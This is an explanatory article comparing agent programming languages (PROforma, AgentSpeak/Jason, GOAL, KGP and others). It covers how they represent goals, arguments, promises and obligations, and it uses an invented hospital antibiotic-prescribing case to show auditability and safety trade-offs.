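# Representing Arguments, Commitments and Obligations in Agent Languages for Safety-Critical Use

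## What it means to represent reasons and duties explicitly

In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of goals. In most agents, the reasons for an action are implicit in the code. The program takes a step because some earlier condition held, and anyone who wants to know why has to read the source. An agent language lets a developer write some of those reasons explicitly, giving a defined form to a goal, an argument for or against an action, a promise to another agent or a duty. The running program can then look up these expressions, reason from them, store them and show them to somebody else.

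Definitions of "agent" vary mostly in how much independence they require. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, repeat a classical definition by Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, in which an agent is a computer system, situated in some environment, that is capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Flexible" means that it responds to events in time, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents and people. Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, first presented in 1991, also require an autonomous agent to be able to set goals as well as achieve them, without outside advice. A hospital program that chooses between two antibiotics could meet the classical definition but not Fox and Krause's.

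### Origins

The Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989 and gave the full account in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993). In object-oriented programming, a module may hold any state and exchange any kind of message. In Shoham's approach, a module's state consists of components such as beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and its messages belong to set types such as informing, requesting and promising. One of his examples is an airline booking program. A passenger with a seat on one flight asks for a seat on another flight the same day. The program answers that it may not double-book, the passenger asks it to get permission, and a supervisor refuses. This exchange is possible only because the program can cite the rule against double booking and ask to be released from it. Shoham's formal language has an operator for obligation that specifies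 the agent that owes, the agent it owes, the time, and the fact to bring about. By default, an obligation persists until the other party releases the agent or the agent finds that it can no longer deliver. The agent cannot cancel its obligations to others on its own. AGENT-0, a deliberately small language, implemented part of this scheme.

John Fox, a cognitive scientist, came to similar ideas through medicine. In the late 1980s his group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London built the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for general practitioners that applied only a handful of general rules to many thousands of facts (Wyatt 2022, *Recollections of John Fox*). Fox and Krause describe some early evidence for this approach, from a comparison on the records of some 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. If-then rules without numbers reached about the same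 diagnostic accuracy as a Bayesian program, roughly 70 per cent, and needed half as much symptom data. This is one old comparison in a narrow field, and it measured accuracy, not safety. Their larger complaint was that neither classical decision theory nor the expert systems of the day represented the decision itself, apparently because a knowledgeable user was always there to supervise. In *The CREDO stack*, Fox traces how this work led to the "domino" model of an agent and to PROforma, a language for clinical decisions and plans.

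### A hospital case

The following case is invented. It is an illustration and not medical advice.

A prescribing agent treats a patient diagnosed with pneumonia at 10:00. Amoxicillin is the first choice, but it is a penicillin, and the patient's record shows a penicillin allergy. A later allergy test may prove negative. Doxycycline is the option for allergic patients. Treatment must start by 14:00. At 10:20 the prescribing agent asks the pharmacy agent, a separate program, to confirm the dose, and it promises to do so within 30 minutes. A hospital rule forbids releasing any unconfirmed dose.

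Nearly every construct that agent languages offer has a place somewhere in this story.

| In the case | Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the pneumonia | Goal | A state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about |
| Amoxicillin, because it is the first choice for pneumonia | Argument | A claim together with the facts and rules offered in its support |
| The recorded allergy speaks against amoxicillin | Attack | One argument gives a reason to reject another, or one of its steps |
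| The pharmacy agent will confirm by 10:50 | Social commitment | A promise by one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) |
| Start treatment by 14:00 | Obligation | A requirement that a norm places on an agent; a norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits |
| Release no unconfirmed dose | Prohibition | What a norm forbids |

Shoham used "obligation" and "commitment" for the same thing. The case shows why it is better to distinguish them. The pharmacy agent took on its 10:50 deadline by promising to meet it, and the prescribing agent could release it from that promise. Nobody promised to meet the 14:00 deadline, and the prescribing agent has no power to waive it. If 14:00 approaches and no confirmation has come, the obligation to start treatment conflicts with the prohibition on release.

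### Facts, rules and exceptions

A knowledge representation language is a notation for writing down what a system takes to be true of its subject, in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) describes a representation as, first of all, a surrogate: it allows a system to work out what would follow from an action by reasoning about the world instead of acting in it. The prescribing agent needs a representation mainly for this purpose, so that it can derive the problem with amoxicillin from the record before any patient takes the drug. The paper also calls a representation a set of ontological commitments, meaning a choice of the terms in which to think about the world. An agent whose notation has no term for a promise therefore cannot describe a broken promise.

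Many agent languages borrow their notation from logic programming. A logic program is a collection of facts and if-then rules, together with an interpreter that works out what follows from them. The developer writes down what follows from what and leaves much of the order of the steps to the interpreter. Fox and Krause give a compact example, here in plain words:

```
P is conceivable  if  no argument eliminates P
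P is possible     if  P is conceivable and some argument supports P
P is plausible    if  P is possible and no argument opposes P
```

If P is "give amoxicillin", the drug's first-choice status supports it. If the developer has classed a recorded allergy as an opposing argument, amoxicillin is possible but not plausible, and doxycycline, which has support and no opposition, ranks higher. If the developer has classed the allergy as eliminating, amoxicillin is not even conceivable. A clinician would care a good deal about which classification the developer chose, and can see it without reading any program logic.

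A negative allergy test would remove the opposing argument, and amoxicillin would become plausible again without anyone editing a rule. Rules that behave this way are called defeasible, which means that their conclusions hold unless there is a stronger reason against them. "Give amoxicillin for pneumonia" is a defeasible rule, and the allergy is the stronger reason. Lawyers draft in much the same way. *Catala*, a programming language for legislation, keeps the structure of general case and exceptions that its designers found in every piece of US and French statute law they looked at. *Catala* (2021) reports that the designers at first let programs compare the priorities of exceptions while running, but this made the meaning of programs nearly impossible to explain, so they settled for a fixed tree of exceptions. A fixed tree could also represent the choice between the two drugs, since the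 allergy test changes a fact and not the ranking of the rules. A more powerful mechanism should be chosen only for a specific need, because a rule system that reviewers cannot follow loses much of its advantage over ordinary code.

### One duty, written two ways

Fox and Krause's rules treat arguments as things that may or may not exist, and that other rules can mention. That is what makes an argument a first-class construct: something the language can name, store, pass on, query and reason about, instead of leaving it implicit in program code. The difference is easiest to see with the ban on unconfirmed doses. In ordinary code a developer might write:

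```
if dose.confirmed:
    release(dose)
```

AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language that Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, has a term for duties. `obl(e)` means that the agent must take action e, and `obl(¬e)` that it must refrain. In that style the same rule reads:

```
obl(¬release(D))  if  dose(D), ¬confirmed(D)
```

The two behave differently only when somebody asks a question, wants an exception, or finds that something has gone wrong.

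At 10:30, with no confirmation yet, a nurse may want to know what currently binds the agent. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) explains that an AOPL policy assigns each state of the world a set of permissions and obligations, drawn from the rules whose conditions hold and which no other rule overrides. The ban on release is in that set at 10:30 and drops out when the confirmation arrives. The if-statement provides no such set to query, so a dose that stays on the shelf looks the same whether the rule blocked its release or the release module crashed.

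Suppose the hospital wanted to add an exception for emergencies, which the case does not include. In ordinary code, a developer would lengthen the condition to `confirmed or emergency`, and after a few such edits no reader could tell the rule from its exceptions. AOPL keeps them separate by leaving the original defeasible rule unchanged, stating the exception in a second rule, and using a `prefer` statement to rank one above the other, as *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes. Making rules easy to override can also be dangerous. In the system of *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a later obligation that falls within an earlier prohibition automatically adds an exception to it. People often intend this when they give a more specific order, but a hurried instruction to release one particular dose could also create an exception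 to a safety rule.

The if-statement is least useful for detecting violations. It expresses the ban only by lacking a branch that releases the dose, so if another part of the program releases it, the system doesn't register a breach. A duty written as a term can be tested for violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to learning agents, gives such a test. The agent has violated an obligation when the knowledge base entails the condition that triggers the duty but does not entail that the required thing holds. It has violated a prohibition when the knowledge base entails the forbidden thing. Missing records affect the two parts of the test differently. If treatment started at 13:40 and nobody entered it, the test raises a false alarm at 14:00, but if somebody released an unconfirmed dose and nobody entered that, the test finds no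 violation.

Systems also differ in how they handle possible violations before they occur. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, treats norms as constraints on the worlds open to the agent. The AOPL framework of 2026 lets the agent consider a violation but assigns a penalty to it. Hard constraints rule out every plan that violates a norm, so they leave the agent with no plan when every available one does, as might happen in the hospital shortly before 14:00. With penalties there is always a least bad option, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be for giving a patient an unconfirmed dose.

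The program can then report mostly by copying out what it already holds: the rule, the condition that triggered it, the time and any exception. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a programming model around this use. It acknowledges the older tradition of beliefs and commitments but starts from the question of what the agent may do, on whose authority, with which tools, under which human checks and with what trace as evidence.

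Languages support these operations unevenly. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) makes obligations into facts that actions can switch on and off, so that a request or a signature can create a duty. It leaves explicit violations, and the further duties they trigger, to future work. A buyer therefore doesn't learn much from a description that says a language "supports obligations". It is more useful to check separately how the language handles querying, overriding, violating and reporting them.

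Naming a variable `duty` does not show that it represents a duty, since a programmer could use it as a counter. Shoham remarked that one might as well call a component "F112" as call it a belief or a commitment unless three conditions are met: there is a precise theory of the term that roughly fits its everyday use, the component is shown to obey the theory, and the theory plays a real role in designing or analysing the machine.

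### What "safety-critical" adds

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. Safety engineers think in terms of hazards, the conditions that can lead to an accident. A textbook chapter, *Safety*, describes their task as avoiding hazards and limiting the harm from accidents that still happen, assuming that some parts of the system are unreliable. The hospital case has at least three hazards: amoxicillin within reach of an allergic patient, a wrong dose, and an untreated infection. An agent that blocks every doubtful action removes the first two hazards but increases the risk from the third.

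It is realistic to assume that any component that learns from data is unreliable. The National Academies note that the best image classifier on a standard benchmark is 97.0 per cent accurate, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm is an error rate of one in a billion. Their committee sees no way for existing machine-learning methods alone to close that gap, and suggests surrounding the learned component with fault detection and other safeguards. An explicit duty could be one such safeguard, because a separate and much simpler program can check a proposed action against it.

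Regulators also hold many safety-critical systems to rigorous requirements, and safety standards call for components that people can interpret and trace. In medicine, interpretability already affects how the law classifies software. According to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, regulators have treated some decision-support programs as medical devices and exempted others, such as programs that analyse no images and allow users to review the basis of a recommendation. The law also expects clinicians to use their own judgement before acting on a program's recommendation. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* stresses that decision-support systems exist to support clinical decisions, not to dictate or execute them. The hypothetical prescribing agent goes beyond support, so when it fails, investigators may have only the agent's records to examine,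 and no clinician's reasoning.

If the patient gets doxycycline at 14:30, the pharmacy agent may have broken its promise, or it may have kept the promise but its message didn't arrive. The prescribing agent may have lacked the 14:00 rule, or it may have had the rule but ranked something else higher. Each of these failures needs a different repair, and a log entry that reads "14:30 doxycycline released" doesn't show which one occurred.

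### Two claims to test

Advocates of explicit constructs make two claims, often together. One is that such constructs make decisions easier to audit, meaning that an outsider can reconstruct what the agent decided, on what grounds and under which rules, with less effort and fewer mistakes. The other is that they make operation safer, so that fewer people are harmed.

Being able to explain an action is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An agent with a wrong allergy entry can explain flawlessly why it gave the patient the wrong drug. A simple interlock on the medicine cabinet can block an unconfirmed dose without representing anything.

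The safety claim has rested on hope for much of its history. Fox (2001), in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, explains why he and Subrata Das built their cancer-care software on logic. They were working on real patient care and wanted tools with a strong enough formal foundation to "provide some guarantees of quality and integrity", and it seemed to them that developing software this way "had to be a good thing". That was a sensible reason to start, but not evidence that the software was safe. Clinical trials of such systems came later, and decision support in general has a mixed record. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports notable setbacks as well as successes, and lists the effect on patient outcomes among the things still unknown.

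To test the audit claim, researchers would give reviewers records from agents with and without explicit constructs and see which reviewers find the cause of a failure. Testing the safety claim is harder because researchers would have to compare harm to patients under two systems that are as similar as possible except for their explicit constructs.

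## Choosing an agent language: how goals and plans are represented

The choice of agent language determines which parts of the hospital case the prescribing agent's program can express directly. Every language below has goals and plans, but in some a goal is a state of the patient, while in others it is little more than the name of a procedure. Few let the program represent its reasons for preferring one plan to another.

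### The domino model

The domino model describes how an agent gets from beliefs to actions. It has six kinds of information (beliefs, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions) and arrows for the processes that derive one kind from another. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) illustrates it with a patient, Joan Smith, who is losing weight for no obvious reason. The agent's belief that she is losing weight raises the goal of finding the cause. This goal leads to several candidate diagnoses, and the agent builds arguments for and against each, requesting tests where it needs more information. If it commits to a diagnosis of gastric ulcer, that new belief raises a new goal, choosing a treatment. The agent goes through the same steps with candidate treatments, and this time it commits to a plan.

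The prescribing agent already has a diagnosis, so it only needs to choose a treatment:

1. The agent believes that the patient has pneumonia and a recorded penicillin allergy.
2. The diagnosis raises the goal of treating the pneumonia.
3. From the goal, its beliefs and its general medical knowledge, the agent generates the candidates amoxicillin and doxycycline.
4. It constructs arguments for and against each candidate. Amoxicillin's first-choice status supports it, and the allergy opposes it.
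5. It combines the arguments into an order of preference and commits to doxycycline.
6. The commitment leads to a plan: get the dose confirmed, then release it.
7. The agent carries out each step once its preconditions hold, and updates its beliefs with what it observes.

Step 5 raises the question of when to stop gathering information. Fox and colleagues propose that an agent should commit when nothing it could still learn would change its preference, or when learning it would do more harm than a wrong decision. In the example, a negative allergy test would put amoxicillin first again, so the agent's preference could still change. But waiting uses up the time before 14:00, and if doxycycline is the wrong choice, a patient without an allergy has received the second-choice drug. Delay is the greater harm here, so the agent should commit now. The theory doesn't specify how harmful each outcome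 is, so somebody at the hospital has to.

Fox and colleagues also write each step as a signature, which specifies what goes in and what comes out but leaves the method open. Four of their signatures cover steps 3 to 6, here with arrows and with "knowledge" for their word "ontology":

```
Goal × Belief × Knowledge              →  Candidate
Candidate × Goal × Belief × Knowledge  →  Candidate × Reason
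Goal × Candidate × Reason              →  Candidate × Merit
Goal × Candidate × Merit × Knowledge   →  Goal × Plan
```

The goal appears again in the output of the last line because the commitment to a plan lasts only as long as the goal does. "Merit" may be a number or a plain ranking. The signatures help developers distinguish faults that look the same from outside. If the agent never gives doxycycline, it may have failed to generate it as a candidate, or it may have generated it but had no argument for it. Developers can tell which happened if the program keeps the intermediate results.

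The domino model resembles the better-known BDI agent, which a developer programs in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). According to Fox, the domino model also lets an agent hold several tentative beliefs, goals or plans at once and argue their merits before it commits to any.

### From R2L to PROforma

The domino model first led to R2L, an extended logic programming language in which the arrows are inferences in specialised logics, each with its own axioms and rules. Fox's group also wanted things that software engineers take for granted, such as modules, reusable components and systematic testing. They therefore developed R2L into PROforma, in which the developer no longer writes the arrows as logic. The arrows from beliefs to commitments became a single kind of object, the decision, and the arrows from commitments to actions became another, the plan. With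 two simpler objects for contact with the outside world, PROforma has four classes of task:

- A decision has a set of candidates, rules for constructing arguments for and against them, and commitment rules that weigh the arguments and pick or recommend a candidate.
- A plan contains other tasks, including smaller plans, in sequence or in parallel. It can have a condition for ending successfully and another for aborting.
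- An action is something done outside the program, such as giving an injection.
- An enquiry gets a missing piece of information from a person, a patient record or another program.

All four task classes inherit some attributes from a general task called a "keystone": a goal, a triggering event, preconditions that must hold before the task starts, and postconditions that hold once it is complete. Each class also has its own attributes. *PROforma* (Fox, Johns and colleagues, 1996) lists five for decisions, of which "mandatory information" is particularly useful for safety. If the developer marks the allergy record as mandatory for the choice of antibiotic, the agent cannot commit to a drug while the record is missing.

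In the original method for writing a PROforma program, the developer first draws the guideline as a diagram, with circles for decisions, rectangles for plans and arrows for the order of tasks, and then fills in a template for each task. One early diagram, of a breast cancer protocol from the Institut Bergonié in Bordeaux, begins with a decision on the type of treatment. One branch is a plan for conservative treatment, which contains a smaller plan for follow-up therapy. The smaller plan includes a decision and a repeated course of drugs. An early asthma application had two "watchdog" decisions, which monitored the patient record for hazards while the rest of the guideline ran. The prescribing agent could use a watchdog to look for a penicillin entered by another route.

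This was a considerable advance on the Arden syntax, an earlier format for sharing medical knowledge. According to the 1996 description, Arden's developers admitted that it had no principled way to represent guidelines more complex than single rules of the form "in this situation, do that".

### AgentSpeak and Jason

Anand Rao designed AgentSpeak in 1996 to narrow the gap between the logical theory of BDI agents and programs that run. Jason is a widely known platform for it. An AgentSpeak program consists mostly of plans that the developer writes in advance, and each plan has a triggering event, a context and a body:

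```
+!treat(P) : pneumonia(P) & not allergic(P, penicillin)
           <- give(P, amoxicillin).

+!treat(P) : pneumonia(P) & allergic(P, penicillin)
           <- give(P, doxycycline).
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event, here the arrival of a goal to treat patient P. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists the steps. When an event occurs, the interpreter collects the plans with a matching trigger and discards those whose context is false. It then picks one of the rest and begins to carry it out one step at a time, alongside whatever else the agent is doing.

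The two plans choose the right drug but contain no argument. The interpreter rejected amoxicillin because a condition was false, but the program doesn't represent the allergy as a reason against the drug. A developer would have to build that representation separately.

The first context also treats a missing allergy record as a clean one. In Jason, `not allergic(P, penicillin)` is true whenever the agent has no belief that the patient is allergic. Jason's stronger negation, `~allergic(P, penicillin)`, requires an explicit belief that the patient is not allergic. A reviewer should check which negation each safety condition uses, because here the choice determines whether a patient with no allergy record gets a penicillin.

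### GOAL

An agent can finish a plan without achieving what the plan was for. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues argue in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that AgentSpeak and its relatives had no way to deal with this because their goals are "goals-to-do", structures made of actions. Their proposed language, GOAL, instead uses "goals-to-be", which describe a state for the agent to reach.

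A GOAL agent keeps a belief base and a goal base, both written in the same logical language. The goal base has to satisfy three conditions:

- The agent does not already believe that the goal holds.
- Each goal is consistent on its own.
- If a goal logically implies something else that meets the first two conditions, that is a goal too.

In GOAL, two goals may contradict each other, since the agent might achieve them at different times. For the same reason, the language does not merge separate goals into one. In the designers' example, an agent that wants to be at home and wants to be at the movies does not therefore want to be in both places at once. A developer who needs two things to be true at the same time has to write them as one goal.

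Actions come from rules that test both bases. `B(x)` means that the agent believes x, and `G(x)` that x is one of its goals:

```
B(confirmed) ∧ G(treatment_started)  →  do(release)
```

A GOAL agent has no stored plan. At each moment it considers the rules whose conditions hold, so the sequence of actions can vary from one run to the next. A sample program from GOAL's designers buys two books online and may buy them in either order or together. This flexibility is harmless when buying books, but in a hospital reviewers have to satisfy themselves that every order the rules permit is acceptable. The designers do supply a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs.

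By default, the agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved, but the programmer can override this with an explicit `drop`. If the pharmacy's confirmation gets lost, `treatment_started` remains in the goal base and the agent can try again, whereas an AgentSpeak plan that has run to its end is gone.

The first condition on the goal base prevents an agent from adopting some safety requirements as goals. "The patient has received no penicillin" is true at 10:00, so the agent already believes it and cannot adopt it as a goal. The agent could do so only after someone had given the patient a penicillin such as amoxicillin. GOAL as first published supports goals for reaching a state but not for preserving one, and much of safety consists of preserving states. The developer therefore has to put such requirements into the conditions of the action rules.

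### KGP agents

*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) specifies KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agents entirely in extended forms of logic programming, so that the formal description stays close to a program that runs. A KGP agent stores its goals as trees. The root is a goal, its children are subgoals, and the leaves form the current plan. Each node has a time variable, and a separate store holds constraints on those variables, for instance that one goal must be achieved before another or within a given period.

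The model also lets an agent plan before it knows everything the plan depends on. In one scenario, a traveller's software assistant plans to buy a plane ticket online without knowing whether it has an internet connection or whether the airline sells tickets to that destination online. It adds subgoals to find out, and buys the ticket only if both are true. The prescribing agent could treat the patient's allergy status in the same way and check it again just before release.

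Most agent architectures fix the order of observing, planning and acting, but a KGP agent derives that order from prioritised rules called a cycle theory. In the standard cycle theory, an unexpected observation makes the agent reconsider its goals before doing anything else. If the allergy test came back negative while the agent was waiting for the pharmacy, it would reconsider its goals before releasing the drug.

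The later observation would also override the earlier record from that moment on. This is correct if the test is sound, but dangerous if somebody entered the result for the wrong patient. Kakas and colleagues concede that this treatment of conflicting observations may be naive in some circumstances.

### What each language has built in

| Language | Goals | Arguments | Social commitments | Obligations |
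|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROforma | Yes, as an attribute of each task | Yes, for and against each candidate | No | No |
| AgentSpeak and Jason | Yes, as events that call plans | No | No | No |
| GOAL | Yes, as states to reach | No | No | No |
| KGP | Yes, as states or actions with times | In part: ranked rules choose between goals | No | Only in an extension, N-KGP |

Accounts of all four languages use the word "commitment" to mean an agent's own decision to accept a belief, pursue a goal or adopt a plan. This can mislead a buyer, because none of the four has a construct for a social commitment such as the pharmacy agent's promise.

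A developer can work around a "no" in the table. Any of these languages can store a fact such as `promised(pharmacy, confirm_dose, "10:50")`, but nothing happens at 10:50 unless the developer has also written rules for keeping, breaking and cancelling promises. Those rules need the same testing as the rest of the program, and another team will probably write them differently.

Other languages do have duties built in. Mascardi and colleagues include two in their survey, Shoham's AGENT-0 and IMPACT, which has operators for what an agent may and must do. BOID adds obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions. N-KGP similarly adds obligations to KGP, but it extends an earlier version of the model, and Kakas and colleagues leave extending the final version to later work. Of the four languages in the table, the only one with full support for arguments has no obligations, so the developer of the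 prescribing agent will have to build support for one or the other.

### One deadline in four notations

The goal "treatment started by 14:00" combines a state to reach, a time limit, and a hospital requirement. It also matters what should happen if the agent misses the deadline, because the patient's pneumonia will still need treatment.

In the style of PROforma, with a simplified layout, a developer might write:

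```
plan             treat_pneumonia
goal             treatment started
trigger          diagnosis is pneumonia
precondition     treatment not started
components       choose_antibiotic    (decision)
                 confirm_dose         (enquiry)
                 start_treatment      (action)
abort condition  time is after 14:00 and treatment not started
postcondition    treatment started
```

A clinician could read this and correct it, but the deadline has become a condition for aborting the plan. At 14:01 the agent abandons the plan, even though the patient now needs treatment more urgently. PROforma allows an aborted plan to trigger another one, so the developer can add a plan that calls a doctor. The link between the two plans is then the only indication that 14:00 was the deadline for treatment rather than the time to stop trying.

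The AgentSpeak version is shorter:

```
+!treatment_started(P)
    : pneumonia(P) & before("14:00")
   <- !drug_chosen(P, D);
      !dose_confirmed(P, D);
      release(P, D).
```

Here `before` is a test that the developer has to supply. The interpreter evaluates the context only when it selects the plan. If it selects the plan at 10:00 and the confirmation takes until 14:25, the agent releases the drug at 14:25 without detecting a problem. If the goal arrives at 14:05, no plan applies, and the patient doesn't get the drug. The program also represents the desired state only by a name, so the interpreter counts the goal as achieved once `release` succeeds, even if the drug is still in a tray at the nurses' station. A more careful program would add a plan that a clock event triggers at 14:00 to check for patients who are still untreated.

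Goals in GOAL describe the state to be achieved, but the language has no notion of time. The basic language is propositional, meaning that its smallest units are whole statements with no internal structure. If the developer chooses the goal `treatment_started`, the agent keeps trying after 14:00, which is clinically sensible, but it can't tell that it is late. If the developer instead chooses `treatment_started_by_1400`, the logic treats it as one indivisible statement, which can never become true if 14:00 passes without treatment. The agent drops only goals that it believes achieved, so it will keep this one indefinitely unless the programmer adds a rule to drop it. GOAL's semantics guarantee that the agent will consider every action again and again, but they set no limit on how long that takes, so the language doesn't guarantee that a deadline will be met.

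KGP comes closest:

```
goals        treatment_started[t1],  dose_confirmed[t2]
constraints  t1 ≤ 14:00,  t2 < t1
```

The agent can now reason about the time limit. If the pharmacy agent reported that it could not confirm before 14:15, the constraints would have no solution, and the agent could detect this well before 14:00, while a person still had time to step in.

None of the four versions records that the hospital imposed the deadline, so "start treatment by 14:00" has the same status as a goal the agent set for itself. A GOAL program, for example, can remove it with a single `drop`, although the prescribing agent has no authority to waive it. Representing a duty as a goal is convenient and may be good enough for a small system, provided that reviewers check every place where the program can abandon goals.

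### Speed, readability and upkeep

More expressive languages tend to require more computation. An AgentSpeak interpreter looks up plans written in advance, whereas a KGP agent constructs its plans by logical inference and checks time constraints as it goes. Mascardi and colleagues judged in 2003 that most executable logic-based languages were too inefficient and scaled too poorly for anything beyond simple prototypes. They still thought these languages worth using, because developers can find mistakes early by running the specification. Computers have become much faster since then, and the prescribing agent has four hours to start a treatment, so speed should not decide the choice of language here, though it might for a surgical robot.

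An application's size is more likely to cause trouble than its speed. *Requirements for guidelines systems* criticises guideline languages, including PROforma, for paying too little attention to real-life complexity. One of its examples is modularity. In large projects, several developers need to work on separate parts without name clashes, and to change the internals of one part without breaking the others. An example with two antibiotics and one allergy is too small to reveal this weakness, which might appear with a hospital's full list of drugs.

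PROforma has the best claim to being readable. Fox reports that clinicians and other non-programmers have built working models in it. Because he designed the language, a buyer should also want independent evidence. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, assessed it in a system for patients with high blood pressure. A project can also run a simple test of its own by reversing the allergy condition in a copy of the program and seeing whether a pharmacist who reads it notices.

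An agent with a readable program may still explain its actions poorly. Pathfinder, a PROforma system for the care of COVID-19 patients, can explain many aspects of its decisions, but Fox admits that it is weak at explaining plans, including the history of its current actions and what it intends to do next. This weakness would matter more in the prescribing agent, which would act by itself, than in Pathfinder, which only makes recommendations for people to approve.

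The languages differ a good deal in the tools available for them. PROforma has had a published standard since 2003. By 2020 it had several execution engines, a downloadable model builder, and a relative of Pathfinder in routine use in the emergency department of a Liverpool hospital, and Fox was drafting requirements for a successor with the working title PROforma 2020. Those details are six years old, so a hospital choosing in 2026 should ask the supplier which version of the language its engine runs, when it last fixed a fault, and who would take over if the supplier closed. Jason is open source, so a buyer can inspect its releases and unresolved faults directly, and could maintain its own copy if necessary. For KGP, Kakas and colleagues describe software for an earlier version of the model and leave the implementation of the final one to future work, which rules it out for most hospitals.

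For the prescribing agent, PROforma is probably the best starting point, because the hard part is choosing between drugs, and clinicians will want to inspect that choice. The agent's duties would need a separate layer. If the agent mainly had to respond to a stream of events from many wards, Jason would be a better fit, but the developers would have to add their own way of representing arguments.

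A newer option is to combine a BDI program with a language model. In the simplest arrangement, the model converts a note such as "came out in hives after penicillin as a child" into the belief `allergic(P, penicillin)`, and the BDI program makes the decision. If the model misreads the note, the error enters the belief base as a fact, and every later step relies on it. Jason can reduce this risk somewhat because it labels each belief with its source, so a developer can write plans that block the release of a drug when it depends on a belief that came only from the model.

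The language model can also write new plans for the agent. If a pharmacist approves each plan before it enters the library, this is a faster way of writing an ordinary program. If the agent adopts the plans while it is running, nobody has reviewed their context conditions, including whether the model wrote `not allergic` where it needed `~allergic`. In both cases, test results for the BDI program alone are weak evidence of how the whole system will behave, so a buyer should ask for results from the whole system, run on real clinical notes.

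## Writing arguments and computing which ones stand

An agent that holds its reasons in explicit form still needs a method for getting from those reasons to a choice. It can weigh them, which means adding up the arguments for and against each option and taking the option with the best total. Or it can let arguments attack one another and act on those that survive. In the hospital case, the two methods can give different results from the same four arguments:

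| Name | Argument |
|---|---|
| A1 | Give amoxicillin, because it is the first choice for pneumonia |
| A2 | Do not give amoxicillin, because the record shows a penicillin allergy |
| D1 | Give doxycycline, because the record shows a penicillin allergy |
| A3 | The patient is not allergic, because a later allergy test was negative |

A3 exists only if the later test proves negative. Until then the agent has A1, A2 and D1.

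### Adding arguments up

In classical logic, a correct argument from true premises settles its conclusion. Medical arguments seldom settle anything, and a clinician usually has several that point in different directions. Fox, Krause and their colleagues therefore developed a logic of argument, LA, in which each argument has, besides its claim and grounds, a sign that indicates which way the grounds bear on the claim. At 10:00 the prescribing agent has these:

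```
(give amoxicillin  :  pneumonia, first choice        :  +)
(give amoxicillin  :  penicillin allergy on record   :  −)
(give doxycycline  :  penicillin allergy on record   :  +)
```

The developer chooses the set of signs. Plus and minus are enough for a simple application. A richer set adds signs for arguments that prove the claim or rule it out, and a numerical set might use probabilities. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 1993) suggests that many quantitative, qualitative and defeasible methods for handling uncertainty share this structure. A project can therefore start with plain signs and move to numbers once it has data to support them.

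PROforma decisions work in the same way. Each argument has a condition and a label such as "for" or "against", and the commitment rule tests the total, which PROforma calls net support. In a simplified layout:

```
decision     choose_antibiotic

candidate    amoxicillin
  for        diagnosis is pneumonia
  against    penicillin allergy on record
  recommend  if net support ≥ 1

candidate    doxycycline
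  for        penicillin allergy on record
  recommend  if net support ≥ 1
```

Before the test, amoxicillin has one argument for and one against, so its net support is 0. Doxycycline's is 1, so the agent recommends it. Fox and colleagues call this way of counting the Bentham rule. They defend such simple rules as practical, since developers often cannot estimate the probabilities objectively or measure costs and benefits on a single scale.

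Simply counting arguments gives trivial reasons the same weight as grave ones. Fox and colleagues ran a simulation, not meant to be medically realistic, in which a cardiology agent chooses between aspirin and clopidogrel for Mrs Smith, a patient with a suspected heart attack. The agent finds that both drugs relieve pain, prevent clots and are easy to obtain, and that aspirin is also cheap, so it provisionally prefers aspirin. A drug-safety agent then finds that Mrs Smith has gastritis, which aspirin makes worse. The cardiology agent adds this argument and switches to clopidogrel. Yet if each of these arguments counts as one, aspirin's low price offsets the danger to the patient, which it shouldn't, and the drugs tie at three. Since the agent did switch, the simulation presumably used weights or arguments that the published description omits.

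PROforma lets the developer give an argument a numerical weight, or label it "excluding", which rules out the candidate whatever its total. Other approaches derive the weights from the contents of the arguments. According to *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019), Fox and Simon Parsons used LA to combine arguments about what an action would bring about with arguments about how good or bad that would be, much like an expected value calculation in decision theory. In *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012), the agent computes the strength of each argument from a store of uncertain knowledge and a store of prioritized goals.

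Weighted arguments can still count a shared ground twice. A2 and D1 come from the same entry in the patient's record, which lowers amoxicillin's score by one point and raises doxycycline's by one. If the entry is wrong, the gap between the two scores is wrong by two points. In *Logic of Probabilistic Arguments*, Das instead combines arguments by building a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts make which others more or less probable. Such a network can represent the allergy once and let both arguments depend on it.

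### Counting the negative test

Suppose the allergy test comes back negative and the developer simply adds the result to the list as another argument for amoxicillin. Amoxicillin now has two arguments for and one against, a net support of 1. Doxycycline's net support is still 1. Both candidates satisfy the commitment rule, so the program recommends both.

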